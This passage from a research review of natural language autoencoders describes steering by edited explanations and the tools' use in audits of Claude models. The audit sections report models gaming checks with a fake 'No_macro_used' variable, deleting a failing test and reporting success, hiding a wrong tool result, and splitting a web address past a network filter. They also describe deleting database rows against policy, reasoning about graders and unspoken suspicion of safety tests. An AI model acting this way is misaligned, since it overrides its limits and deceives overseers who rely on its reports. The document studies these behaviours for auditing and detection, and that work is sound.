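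A linear probe on the same activations did better, scoring 0.765 to the classifier's 0.577 in one comparison, so the activations contained relevant information that the explanations did not convey. The probe may have detected something related to being swayed, such as a weak initial preference, which makes a model easier to sway. Its score therefore doesn't show that the model represented having been swayed, but an auditor could still have used the information it detected.

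Sood tested whether training would reward explanations for reporting whether the user's opinion had swayed the model. She added a sentence to each explanation that reported this correctly, and reconstruction was no better than with a sentence that said the opposite. This fits Bazzani and Mossing's idea that reconstruction doesn't reward some information. But the reconstructor's training probably included few such sentences, so it may never have learned to use them. Retraining the reconstructor would make the test fairer.

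Sood's work also gives a reason for caution about language-model judges, on which most of these evaluations rely. Sood inserted a distinctive word into every explanation from a swayed model and into no others, then asked a judge to tell the two kinds apart. The judge missed the word, so a judge's failure to find a sign of something in an explanation doesn't show that the sign is absent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also turned verbalizers into activation oracles, which answer questions about activations. They started with the Opus 4.6 verbalizer at four stages of NLA training and trained each version to answer these questions. All four did better than a plain copy of Opus 4.6 given the same question-answering training. But more reinforcement learning during NLA training did not reliably help, and the version that had received only the warm start sometimes beat the later ones.

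The team also prepared some models more simply, by training them to reproduce up to 50 tokens of the text before an activation. These models took less compute to train than the verbalizers and often did about as well, which gives some support to the view that much of the success on such tests comes from recovering the text. But after two or three million training examples, they ignored the question in the test with hints and tried to reproduce the text instead. Scores shifted by about 10% in either direction when the team reworded a question, so small differences between the versions mean little.

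## Editing an explanation to change the model's behaviour

An explanation can match both the source text and the model's answer without describing anything the model used to produce that answer. To test this, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes accordingly. An NLA makes the change easy to specify because its reconstructor can turn any text into a vector. A researcher edits a few words of an explanation, and the reconstructor converts the edit into a change to the activation.

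### From an edited sentence to a vector

Adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour is known as steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtain the vector from an edited explanation:

1. The verbalizer writes an explanation *z* of the activation *h* at one token.
2. The researchers change some of its words, which gives a second text, *z*′.
3. The reconstructor *R* turns both texts into vectors.
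4. The code subtracts one vector from the other: Δ = *R*(*z*′) − *R*(*z*).
5. The target model processes the prompt again, and the code adds a rescaled Δ to the activation at the same token and layer.

The last step uses the formula

new *h* = *h* + α · ‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The strength α sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation. With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as *h*. If the two are at right angles, adding it turns the activation by about 27 degrees.

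The subtraction helps because neither rebuilt vector is very accurate. It cancels the errors they share, along with most of the effect of the sentences the researchers left unchanged.

The formula doesn't depend on the original length of Δ, so a small edit can have a large effect. Denamganaï measured a shift of 1.6 degrees for a one-token change. For vectors of length 1, that is a distance of 0.028, and steering at α = 0.5 would make it about 18 times as large. A strong effect on the output therefore doesn't show that the edited words described a large part of the activation.

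### From rabbit to mouse

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found that Claude Haiku 3.5 considers possible rhymes for a couplet before it starts the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on Opus 4.6. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

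The explanation at the line break mentions a rabbit many times, before the model has written any of the second line. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation, then steered the model only at the line break.

With α at 0.5 or above, "rabbit" no longer appeared at the end of the second line. The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the team puts the success rate at about 50%. Fewer than 80% of the completions ended in one of these words, and some were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Another included a note in brackets that the humour was intentional.

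Even the successful lines do not rhyme with "grab it". If the edit had given Opus 4.6 a different plan for the couplet, the new line would probably still rhyme. The added vector seems to have pushed the model towards the new words strongly enough to override the rhyme. The team also concludes that the edit does not produce a fully coherent alternative plan. It suggests this may be because the plan matters most at a different layer, because it is spread over several tokens, or because the reconstructor rebuilds it imperfectly.

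#### Replacing the activation outright

The team also tried a more direct intervention, which replaces the activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited explanation:

new *h* = ‖*h*‖ · *R*(*z*′) / ‖*R*(*z*′)‖

Replacing the activation is a more demanding test of the NLA than steering. Steering keeps the original activation and adds to it, whereas replacement discards everything the explanation failed to capture. Replacement also has no strength setting to adjust.

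Replacing the activation at the line break did not change Opus 4.6's behaviour. The model may have recovered "rabbit" from the line break's activations at earlier layers or from the tokens before it, since later tokens can still draw on both. On Haiku 3.5, replacement at the line break consistently produced "mouse". That test used an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. This supports the idea that the Opus 4.6 NLA was trained at the wrong layer for this purpose, but the two tests also used different models, so the layer may not fully explain the difference.

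Another weakness of the couplet as a test is that the word "mouse" appears in both the edited explanation and the output. The vector might make the model more likely to write "mouse" in any context, whether or not it had planned the rhyme.

### From reward to penalty

A second experiment avoids this problem and adapts a task from Nitishinskaya and Schoen's *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*. The user asks for a random odd integer between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contains a reward function that gives a reward of 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one.

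Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number without the system prompt, but with it the model almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. The NLA explanations do mention the reward, as well as a suspicion that this is an alignment test. They also mention both odd and even answers without settling on one. The team chose the task to study unspoken reasoning about graders, which NLAs had also suggested in Claude Mythos Preview.

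The team changed statements that even numbers earn a reward into statements that they earn a penalty. It steered only at the ">" token that closes the tag around the reward function, where the explanations referred to the reward most strongly. To reduce noise, the team sampled five explanations of this token, edited each one, and averaged the resulting differences. It repeated this procedure ten times with new explanations.

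Steering from "reward" to "penalty" increased odd answers more than steering with a random vector did. The model still answered with a number every time, so the vector had not simply made its output incoherent.

This is stronger evidence than the couplet because the edit did not swap "even" for "odd". A vector that only promoted words about penalties would not obviously change which number the model gives. The steered token also comes before the user's request, so the model could not yet have chosen an answer. The change must have affected how the model later used the reward rule.

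#### What the model may have represented

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the explanation captures a latent belief that influences the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading, in which adding the vector may simply work like changing the prompt to tell the model that even numbers earn a penalty. On that reading, the activation affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain output.

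Results from the original task make the comparison with an edited prompt plausible. Nitishinskaya and Schoen studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training. The model followed a hint favouring odd numbers when the field in the prompt was named something like "reward", but not when it had a negative name like "cost" or "loss". Changing a word in the prompt had a similar effect to Anthropic's edit to the explanation, though in a different model.

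The edit might also work by erasing the reward rule instead of reversing it. Opus 4.6 gives odd numbers when there is no rule, so weakening the word "reward" could be enough to restore them. The random vector controls for general disruption of the activation, but not for removal of the reward rule. To test this, one could compare the edit with one that deletes every mention of a reward, or start with a penalty for even numbers and see whether the reverse edit produces even numbers.

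A random vector can be too easy a control to beat. Editing explanations to correct Gemma's mistakes on maths problems fixed 11 of 65 answers, but vectors borrowed from other problems fixed 10.

#### A fragile setup

The behaviour the team changed was already unstable. Whether Opus 4.6 gives an even or an odd number depends on small details of the prompt and on tiny numerical differences in how the hardware runs the model. Changing the size of the reward can greatly change the proportion of even answers.

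The team also reports that the experiment appears impossible to replicate through Anthropic's public API, apparently because the result depends on particular sampling settings. The team suggests that such a simple task may not elicit robust behaviour from Opus 4.6. The comparison with random vectors is still evidence that the edit worked, but a model whose answer changes so easily is probably easier to steer than one with a firm tendency.

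### A direction that shortens reasoning

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tested whether edits can also change how a model reasons over a long answer. Qwen3-1.7B writes out its reasoning before it answers and often stops to check its work in paragraphs that begin with "Wait" or "But". Many of these checks do not change the answer.

Vitenko trained an NLA on layer 20 of this model, then took one correct solution to a competition problem. At 35 of the solution's paragraph breaks, the next paragraph began with an expression of doubt. The verbalizer wrote an explanation at each of these breaks, and the last paragraph of each explanation predicted the text to come. Vitenko replaced that last paragraph with the same one every time, which predicted that the solution would continue, for example with "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows."

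The reconstructor turned each pair of explanations into a difference vector. Vitenko scaled the 35 differences to equal length, averaged them and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a single direction, *N*, for use on all other problems:

new *h* = *h* + α · ‖*h*‖ · *N*

The code adds *N* at every paragraph break in the reasoning after the first 256 tokens. It doesn't need the verbalizer or the reconstructor while the model is answering.

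#### Testing one edit at a time

Before using the average, Vitenko tested individual edits at 200 breaks before ordinary paragraphs and 200 breaks before "Wait". A second edit did the opposite of the first, by predicting that the model would double-check. The following figures give the share of continuations in which the next paragraph started with doubt:

| Added at the break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
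|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The two edits had different effects, each matching the edit's text. Vitenko used a low strength, α = 0.25, because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt. This is a reason to be cautious about the couplet result, since "rabbit" disappeared only at 0.5 or above, although the models and tasks differ. The couplet's other weakness also applies here, because the edit predicting doubt contains the word "Wait".

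#### Comparison with a direction made without an NLA

For comparison, Vitenko built a direction directly from activations. It is the average activation before ordinary paragraphs minus the average before "Wait" paragraphs, taken from 297 correct solutions. Another baseline simply asked the model to be concise. The next table shows the reduction in generated tokens and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on 997 school maths problems that the model reliably solves and on MATH-500, a harder set:

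| Method | School problems: tokens saved | Accuracy | MATH-500: tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERS | 42.9% | −0.78 | 31.3% | −3.05 |
| Direction without an NLA | 26.8% | −0.30 | 20.1% | −1.45 |
| Request to be concise | 37.0% | −0.55 | 23.9% | −1.75 |

Random vectors never shortened the answers, so the reduction depends on the direction. VERS cut the most tokens but also reduced accuracy the most. Vitenko had tuned the strength and starting point separately for each direction, so the table compares two working methods, not the directions under identical conditions. In a smaller test at equal strength, both directions removed about 90% of the doubt paragraphs, but VERS shortened the median reasoning by 55% and the other direction by 27%. VERS therefore does more than remove words such as "Wait".

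On competition problems, VERS saved only 14.1% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 7 points. Accuracy may have fallen because VERS removed some necessary checks, but Vitenko did not separate this from other effects of steering.

#### How much the verbalizer contributed

Vitenko acknowledges not having tested whether VERS needs the verbalizer. The reconstructor might produce a similar direction from two handwritten texts, one about checking and one about continuing.

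Vitenko's other measurements make this fairly likely. Directions built from different solutions or different paragraph breaks were almost the same, with cosines between 0.93 and 0.999. Rewording the replacement paragraph changed the direction more, with an average cosine of 0.754 across five versions. The direction seems to depend more on what Vitenko wrote than on which activations the verbalizer explained. If so, VERS is good evidence that the reconstructor can turn text into useful vectors, but weak evidence that the verbalizer describes activations correctly.

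The text of an edit also doesn't reliably predict its effect. Vitenko averaged the edits predicting doubt at the same 35 breaks, and the resulting direction did not measurably increase the number of doubt paragraphs, whereas reversing *N* at α = 0.25 raised the average from 28.7 to 53.2 per answer. Vitenko suggests that the activations at those breaks may already have contained most of the doubt the edit was meant to add.

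### What a successful edit supports

These experiments show that some of the content in explanations corresponds to directions that affect behaviour, but not that every sentence is true. The explanation of the couplet's line break includes an invented line about painting in a white jacket. The team left this line in both versions, so the subtraction removes most of its influence and the steering can work whether the line is true or false. In VERS, an explanation correctly indicated that the model had found a contradiction, but quoted a sentence that was not in the solution.

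Steering can also introduce content that was not in the activation. Opus 4.6 presumably had no plan to write about a mouse before the team added the vector, so the appearance of "mouse" shows that the reconstructor can produce an effective vector for that idea. The disappearance of "rabbit" is more relevant to whether the original explanation was correct, but a strong push towards "mouse" could displace "rabbit" even if the model had not planned to write about a rabbit. A cleaner test would remove "rabbit" from the explanation without naming another animal.

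Šekrst and Geld suggest using the same procedure to check explanations clause by clause. Suppose an explanation attributes an apologetic tone to a decision to soften bad news. A researcher could change the clause to describe a decision to be blunt, and measure how far the rebuilt vector moves. If the vector does not move, the reconstruction score does not support the clause, and Šekrst and Geld would mark the clause as unverified. If it does move, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether the answer becomes blunter.

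Before rescaling, the researcher would have to measure how far the edit moved the vector, because the steering formula scales even a negligible difference to the full chosen strength. A blunter answer would support a link between the vector and the tone, but not necessarily the claim that the model had made a decision. An unchanged answer would not refute the clause, since the NLA may read a layer where the relevant state has little effect.

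## What NLAs found in audits of Claude

Before Anthropic releases a model, its auditors put the model in simulated situations and look for behaviour that would be harmful in real use. They often begin with a transcript in which the model did something strange, and have only a vague idea of the reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find NLAs useful at this point because nobody has to formulate a precise question first. They work as follows:

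1. Run the NLA on many tokens of the transcript and look for themes that recur, since recurring claims are more likely to be true.
2. Form a hypothesis about what caused the behaviour.
3. Test the hypothesis with a method that doesn't rely on the NLA, such as changing the prompt, searching the training data or tracing the model's computation.

The methods in the last step can be expensive, so the NLA mainly helps auditors decide which hypotheses are worth testing.

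### Replies in Russian

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian after the user mentioned vodka, but that word doesn't seem to have caused the switch. The NLA explanations already referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the team changed the word to "champagne".

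The team then counted how often the explanations mentioned each language in five transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The explanations mentioned the reply's language long before the reply began. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero throughout, so the verbalizer was not simply prone to mentioning foreign languages.

According to the explanations, the model suspected that the user's first language was not English, though the prompts contained little evidence of this. The team guessed that in some of the supervised training examples, the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint signs of a prompt's original language. The team later found such examples in the training data.

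This is good support for the hypothesis, because the hypothesis predicted a very specific fault. Proving that the faulty data caused the replies would require retraining the model without it. It is less clear how much the auditors needed the NLA, since Karvonen and colleagues found that older Claude models could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. But the NLA did show that the model represented the language before the user mentioned vodka, which would be hard to learn from the transcript alone.

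### A tool result the model ignored

The auditors also noticed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was wrong or surprising. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

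The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later used that answer instead of the tool's. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that the model noticed the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive the user.

They checked this account with attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how much each active SAE feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still processing the problem. The model's answer drew more on this early result than on the tool's output, though both contributed.

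The graphs confirm that the model had computed the answer in advance, but they don't test the conclusion about deception, which rests on where the word appeared in the explanations. The NLA could have missed an earlier intention to deceive, so the lack of references to deception before the answer is fairly weak evidence that the model had no such intention.

### Reasoning about graders

During reinforcement learning, a program or another model grades the model's work. If the model learns to get high grades instead of doing what the user wants, it may behave well only when it expects to be graded. Anthropic has used NLAs to look for reasoning about grading in several models and has published the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models.

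#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview describes a training task that the model had to complete without macros, Python or scripts. The model used macros anyway. At the top of its script, it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" and never used it. NLA explanations at these tokens described the variable as a way to mislead an automated checker, and others contained speculation about what the grader would inspect, although the model's own text never mentioned a grader.

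In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The NLA explanations for about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader, and some described worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

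A reader could suspect deception in both transcripts without an NLA, since the variable was useless and its value was false. In the second task, the system prompt also told the model how it would earn its reward, so it would be unsurprising if the model thought about grading. SAEs partly supported the NLA explanations. A feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic still trusts the explanations because so many of them agreed, and suspects that its SAEs were too small to have learned the feature. It did not test whether the reasoning about graders affected what the model did.

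Bazzani and Mossing also mention that an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain higher system privileges and then removed the evidence. The explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

#### Claude Opus 4.8

Individual transcripts can't show how common such reasoning is, so Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning for the model's *System Card* (2026). It applied the verbalizer at 50 random tokens in each episode, and a Claude-based classifier judged whether the explanations reflected reasoning about a grader.

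In about 5% of episodes, the explanations mentioned a grader when neither the prompt nor the model's output did. A second classifier flagged 0.5% of all episodes as cases where the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader. That figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading.

Anthropic does not consider these numbers precise. The true rate could be higher, because the method covers only a small fraction of the tokens, and the company is not fully confident in its classifiers. The 5% is also an average over training and may not describe the released model. Still, the company concludes that reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to detect whether the model is aware of graders.

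#### Later models

For the next two cards, Anthropic gave an NLA to a Claude-based investigator and told it to look for conflicts between a model's internal representations and its stated reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same model, describes a coding task whose reference solution was in the project's history. The model copied from the solution and justified its choice as ordinary engineering. An NLA explanation from that point referred to reasoning that had to look like good practice rather than like "matching the grader".

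In another transcript, the model had been told not to access the internet directly, and a filter had blocked its first attempt. It said it was only checking whether the network was reachable, but it split the web address into fragments to get past the filter. The explanations described this as a trick, though the split address in the command was already clear evidence of that.

Anthropic also reports that awareness of graders increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. According to a summary of the card by the website Digital Applied (2026), about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking showed hidden awareness of a grader, and 6% showed active exploitation. These rates aren't comparable with the 5% and 0.5% for Opus 4.8, which come from a much broader sample.

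By July, the investigator was working through large numbers of transcripts that other monitoring systems had flagged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 groups the findings into six recurring themes, including treating the task as a graded test, knowingly inventing facts, and assuming that the user had approved a destructive action.

In one example, Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would make it count the same receipt twice. In its written reasoning, it planned to include both charges and point out the overlap. The explanations at those tokens contained phrases such as "maybe the grader is lenient", although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap. The explanations suggest that the model may have left this out because it thought a grader might be lenient,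 but it may also have simply forgotten.

In a second example, a policy blocked the model from deleting rows of a production database, but the model found a workaround and deleted them without asking. Explanations from just before the deletion suggested that the user had given permission, which the user had not. If the explanations accurately describe the model's activations, the model may have acted on a false belief rather than in deliberate defiance, which would call for a different remedy. But the verbalizer sometimes invents quotations, so it could also have invented the permission. The transcript does not show whether the error came from the verbalizer or the model being audited.

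Anthropic's way of finding these examples will turn up some discrepancies by chance, because an investigator is told to look for hidden discrepancies in thousands of partly false explanations. The transcripts also come from a pool that was already suspicious, so the themes don't show how often the model reasons this way in ordinary use. Anthropic warns that an explanation alone shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about that concept or acting on it.

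### Measuring an unspoken suspicion of being tested

If a model recognises a safety test, it may behave better than it would in real use. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined and never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

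Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in each transcript. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and obtained an NLA explanation for each. A language-model grader then judged whether each explanation showed awareness of an evaluation. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one explanation did.

The grader had to distinguish a reference to a test from a description of the task. It accepted "Consistent with swebench task format", which names the coding benchmark SWE-bench, but not a remark that a question followed the format of an Indian chemistry exam. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and their grades matched the grader's on 97% of them.

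That agreement sounds high, but a transcript gives the grader 50 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepted 3% of explanations, and its errors were independent, it would flag

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

of transcripts in which no explanation showed awareness. The low rates on real conversations show that its false alarms must be far rarer than this on ordinary text.

To test the measure, the team made three kinds of change that should strengthen or weaken the model's suspicion.

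#### Evaluations and real use

The team compared 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, with transcripts of real use. Anthropic gives these figures for the share of transcripts that counted as aware:

| Transcripts | Counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Claude.ai conversations whose users had opted in to training | Under 1% |

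In the destructive-coding test, Claude never stated a suspicion. The team also checked 50 transcripts of Anthropic employees using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and the method flagged two. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so it made sense for the explanations to mention evaluations.

The team treats this 4% as a rough level of noise and counts ten of the 16 evaluations as above it, with rates of more than 5%. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced a suspicion. However, the 4% is two out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate of 6% or 7% isn't clearly above the noise, while the 26% on SWE-bench Verified is.

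The high SWE-bench figure may have little bearing on safety. SWE-bench is a public benchmark, and explanations sometimes mention it by name. A model can recognise a familiar type of coding problem without suspecting that anyone is judging its conduct, but the grader counts either as awareness of an evaluation.

#### Steering

The team also changed the model's activations directly by adding steering vectors at every layer, with a strength of 0.1 relative to the average activation length at the middle layer. They built these vectors by subtracting activations on a control prompt from activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested.

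On all six evaluations in this experiment, steering the model towards the idea of testing raised the measured awareness, and steering it away lowered it. This held even on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, where the model never mentioned a test. The team also re-examined transcripts from the original audit of Opus 4.6, in which auditors had steered the model away from the idea at several strengths. Six of the nine evaluations showed almost no awareness to begin with. In the other three, both measured and stated awareness fell steadily as the steering grew stronger.

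#### More realistic prompts

Finally, the team had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. One multiple-choice question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in the lab and wanted to know which form they had. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

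#### What the three results establish

The measure changed in the expected direction each time, but two of the comparisons share a weakness. One compares evaluations with real conversations and the other compares realistic prompts with the originals, so the text differs in both. If the verbalizer itself inferred from an exam question that the prompt was a test, the measure would be higher on evaluations and lower on realistic prompts, regardless of what the target model had concluded.

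Steering gives better evidence because it changes the activations without changing the prompt. Adding a vector for "testing" and finding the idea in the explanations shows only that the verbalizer can report it. The decline in these reports when the team steered the other way is more informative, because it suggests that they normally depend on that part of the activation. But steering also changes what the model writes, so the text was not entirely constant.

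Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that one could ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. They prefer the NLA because asking could prompt the model to combine clues it had not combined while answering, and because a deceptive model might lie. They also acknowledge that linear probes might work.

In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found only a weak correlation between a probe for evaluation awareness and judgements based on the NLA, though it considers the probe noisy. Taken alone, the NLA results resembled those for Opus 4.6, with much more awareness in simulated audits than in real use. In 465 Claude Code transcripts, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed an unspoken suspicion of being tested. But the company notes that real conversations with higher stakes might produce more false alarms.

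#### Why the blackmail test is an exception

On the blackmail test, the NLA found less awareness than the model openly expressed. This was the only evaluation where the model voiced a suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. The responses are thousands of tokens long, and the suspicion takes up only a small part of them, so a random sample can easily miss it. For example, if the relevant passage covers 50 tokens out of 4,000, the chance that at least one of 50 random tokens falls within it is

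1 − (1 − 50/4,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 47%

Sampling is only part of the reason, since the team found that even tokens right next to a stated suspicion had explanations that didn't mention it. The NLA can therefore miss a suspicion while the model is expressing it, so a low score doesn't show that the model mistakes a test for a real situation.

#### Why the percentages are relative

A score of 26% does not mean that the model thinks there is a 26% chance of a test, or that it is aware of the test in exactly 26% of cases. The rule that one explanation in 50 is enough was an arbitrary choice. If each explanation has a probability *p* of being positive, independently of the others, the share of transcripts that count as aware is

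1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

A score of 26% then corresponds to *p* ≈ 0.6%. With ten tokens per transcript instead of 50, the same explanations would give about 6%, and with 200 tokens they would give about 70%. The explanations within a transcript are related, so the exact numbers would differ, but the score would still depend heavily on how many tokens are sampled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

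To test whether this suspicion changes behaviour, Anthropic suppressed vectors related to evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, especially cooperation with misuse. Anthropic saw a similar increase with Opus 4.8, but unrelated control vectors also increased misaligned behaviour, though by less, and the steering made the model's output worse. The evaluation-awareness vectors came from pairs of prompts, not from NLA explanations. The experiments therefore suggest that good results on safety tests depend partly on the model recognising the tests, but they don't show that the NLA identifies the cases where this happens.

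### The auditing game

The case studies have no known correct answers to check against, so the team also used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden flaw was already known. Anthropic had created it for an earlier auditing game, in which auditors try to find out what is wrong with a model.

Anthropic first trained this model on invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper lists 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and, more harmfully, lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal the reason. To win the game, an auditor must discover that the model knows it is exploiting errors in reward models, rather than just find individual habits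 such as adding chocolate to recipes.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team chose because it had no information about the earlier study. The agent could prompt the model and, depending on the condition, search its training data or use an SAE or an NLA. Opus 4.6 graded the agent's reports.

Anthropic reports that without access to the training data, the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. In a typical win, the agent prompted the model to show one of its habits and ran the NLA over the response. Some explanations described the habit as a known bias of reward models, most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

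This is a clear improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect a habit to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agent found. The grading may also have favoured the NLA somewhat. The team found that an earlier version of the grader gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to correct this. They adjusted the grader until it matched their judgement of 22 reports, so its agreement on those reports is not an independent check.

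The NLA improved the agent's success rate when the agent had all of the training data. It made no difference when the agent had only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, because the agent usually searched for "reward model" and found them almost at once. Surprisingly, agents with all of the data did worse than those with only the pretraining data, apparently because they expected the fault to lie in the later stages of training and searched there.

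#### Why the SAE did not help

SAEs did not reliably improve the success rate in any condition. They revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. In earlier research, an SAE had helped auditors win this game, but only when its training data included the invented documents. This time, the team trained both the SAE and the NLA on generic text without those documents.

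The NLA still had an advantage in this comparison. It started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the documents, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary from scratch.

#### Whose knowledge the explanations contain

This shared knowledge also makes the result harder to interpret. When an explanation mentions the Oxford study, the activation may represent only a recipe with chocolate, and the verbalizer may add the rest from its own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training bringing out the model's latent knowledge.

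The difference hardly matters for winning the game, because the auditor has to show that the model knows about the biases, and a copy of the model that describes them is good evidence of that. But it matters a lot if an auditor wants to claim that the model was thinking about reward models when it wrote the recipe.

One could test this by starting the NLA from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and applying it to the altered version. Torrielli and colleagues did something similar with open models, applying the released verbalizers, without further training, to twelve models that were each fine-tuned to hide a secret word. The word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of positions, so a verbalizer can find a fine-tuned secret from the activations alone. But a single word that the model is hinting at is probably easier to find than the reason behind dozens of habits.

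### How the choice of layer affects the findings

For the auditing game, the team trained NLAs at a layer just before the middle of the model, because earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias there. They also trained NLAs at their usual layer, two-thirds of the way through. Explanations from those NLAs often included specific habits of the model but never the idea of exploiting reward models.

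An auditor with an NLA for only the later layer would have found the chocolate but not the motive. The success rate of 12% to 15% therefore depended on knowing which layer to examine, and an auditor of a new model would not know that. Training an NLA at every layer would solve this but would be very expensive.

Bazzani and Mossing found a similar effect in Qwen3-8B. Their standard NLA was trained only on activations from layer 24, but on six models with secret words, it revealed the word more reliably when given activations from an early layer. When they inserted a concept at layer 12, the NLA also revealed it more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. Evidently, information can become harder to read, or disappear, between the layer where the model uses it and the layer the NLA was trained on.

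More training doesn't guarantee that an NLA will find a given idea. In the auditing game, references to reward models generally became more common as the NLA trained, but with a sharp peak about halfway through that the team can't explain. An auditor using an NLA checkpoint from a different point in training could have formed a different impression of the same model.

### Training a model against the readings

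If NLAs reveal unwanted reasoning, a developer might be tempted to train the target model by penalising it whenever the explanations look suspicious. Nobody has reported doing this. Anthropic has said that it never used SAE features as a direct training signal for Opus 4.8, or probe scores as one for Mythos 5. In both cases, it did sometimes fix problems in training that these other tools had revealed.

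Philipp Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, fears that rewarding models for harmless-looking explanations would teach them to satisfy the reader and make NLAs less useful for audits. A model could earn the reward by no longer reasoning about graders, which is what the developer wants. But it could also do that reasoning at a layer the NLA doesn't read, or represent it in a form that the verbalizer describes as something innocent. The explanations would look equally harmless in all three cases. The auditing game shows that a model doesn't need an elaborate way to hide its reasoning, since an NLA at the wrong layer missed the motive of a model that nobody had trained to evade it.

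Fixing the training environment after reading the explanations is much safer than rewarding the model when its explanations look harmless, because the model gets no direct signal about what the NLA found. But a developer who keeps changing the training process until the explanations look harmless, and judges success only by them, could still end up selecting a model whose problems the NLA can't detect. Independent tests that the developer doesn't use to guide these changes would help show whether the problems are gone.

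*Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes the closest experiment so far, which tried to make small models easier to read by training them to bring their activations closer to the reconstructions. The training did not reward harmless content. A reconstruction always omits something, and this objective treats whatever it omits as an error. The models reduced the error by removing information from their activations. Even newly trained probes could not recover the information, so it was gone and not merely in a different form. This happened at every strength the study tested. The models still predicted text as well as before, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the loss.

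## Variants that read more layers, longer passages or other models

An NLA trained with the original recipe reads one layer at one token, so it can miss an idea that the target model represents at another layer, as happened with the hidden motive in the auditing game. It is also slow, because each explanation takes about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript much longer than 10,000 tokens, and production audits often involve longer ones. For the same reason, they rule out running one on every token that a model processes during reinforcement learning, where SAEs or probes might be fast enough.

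### Reading many layers

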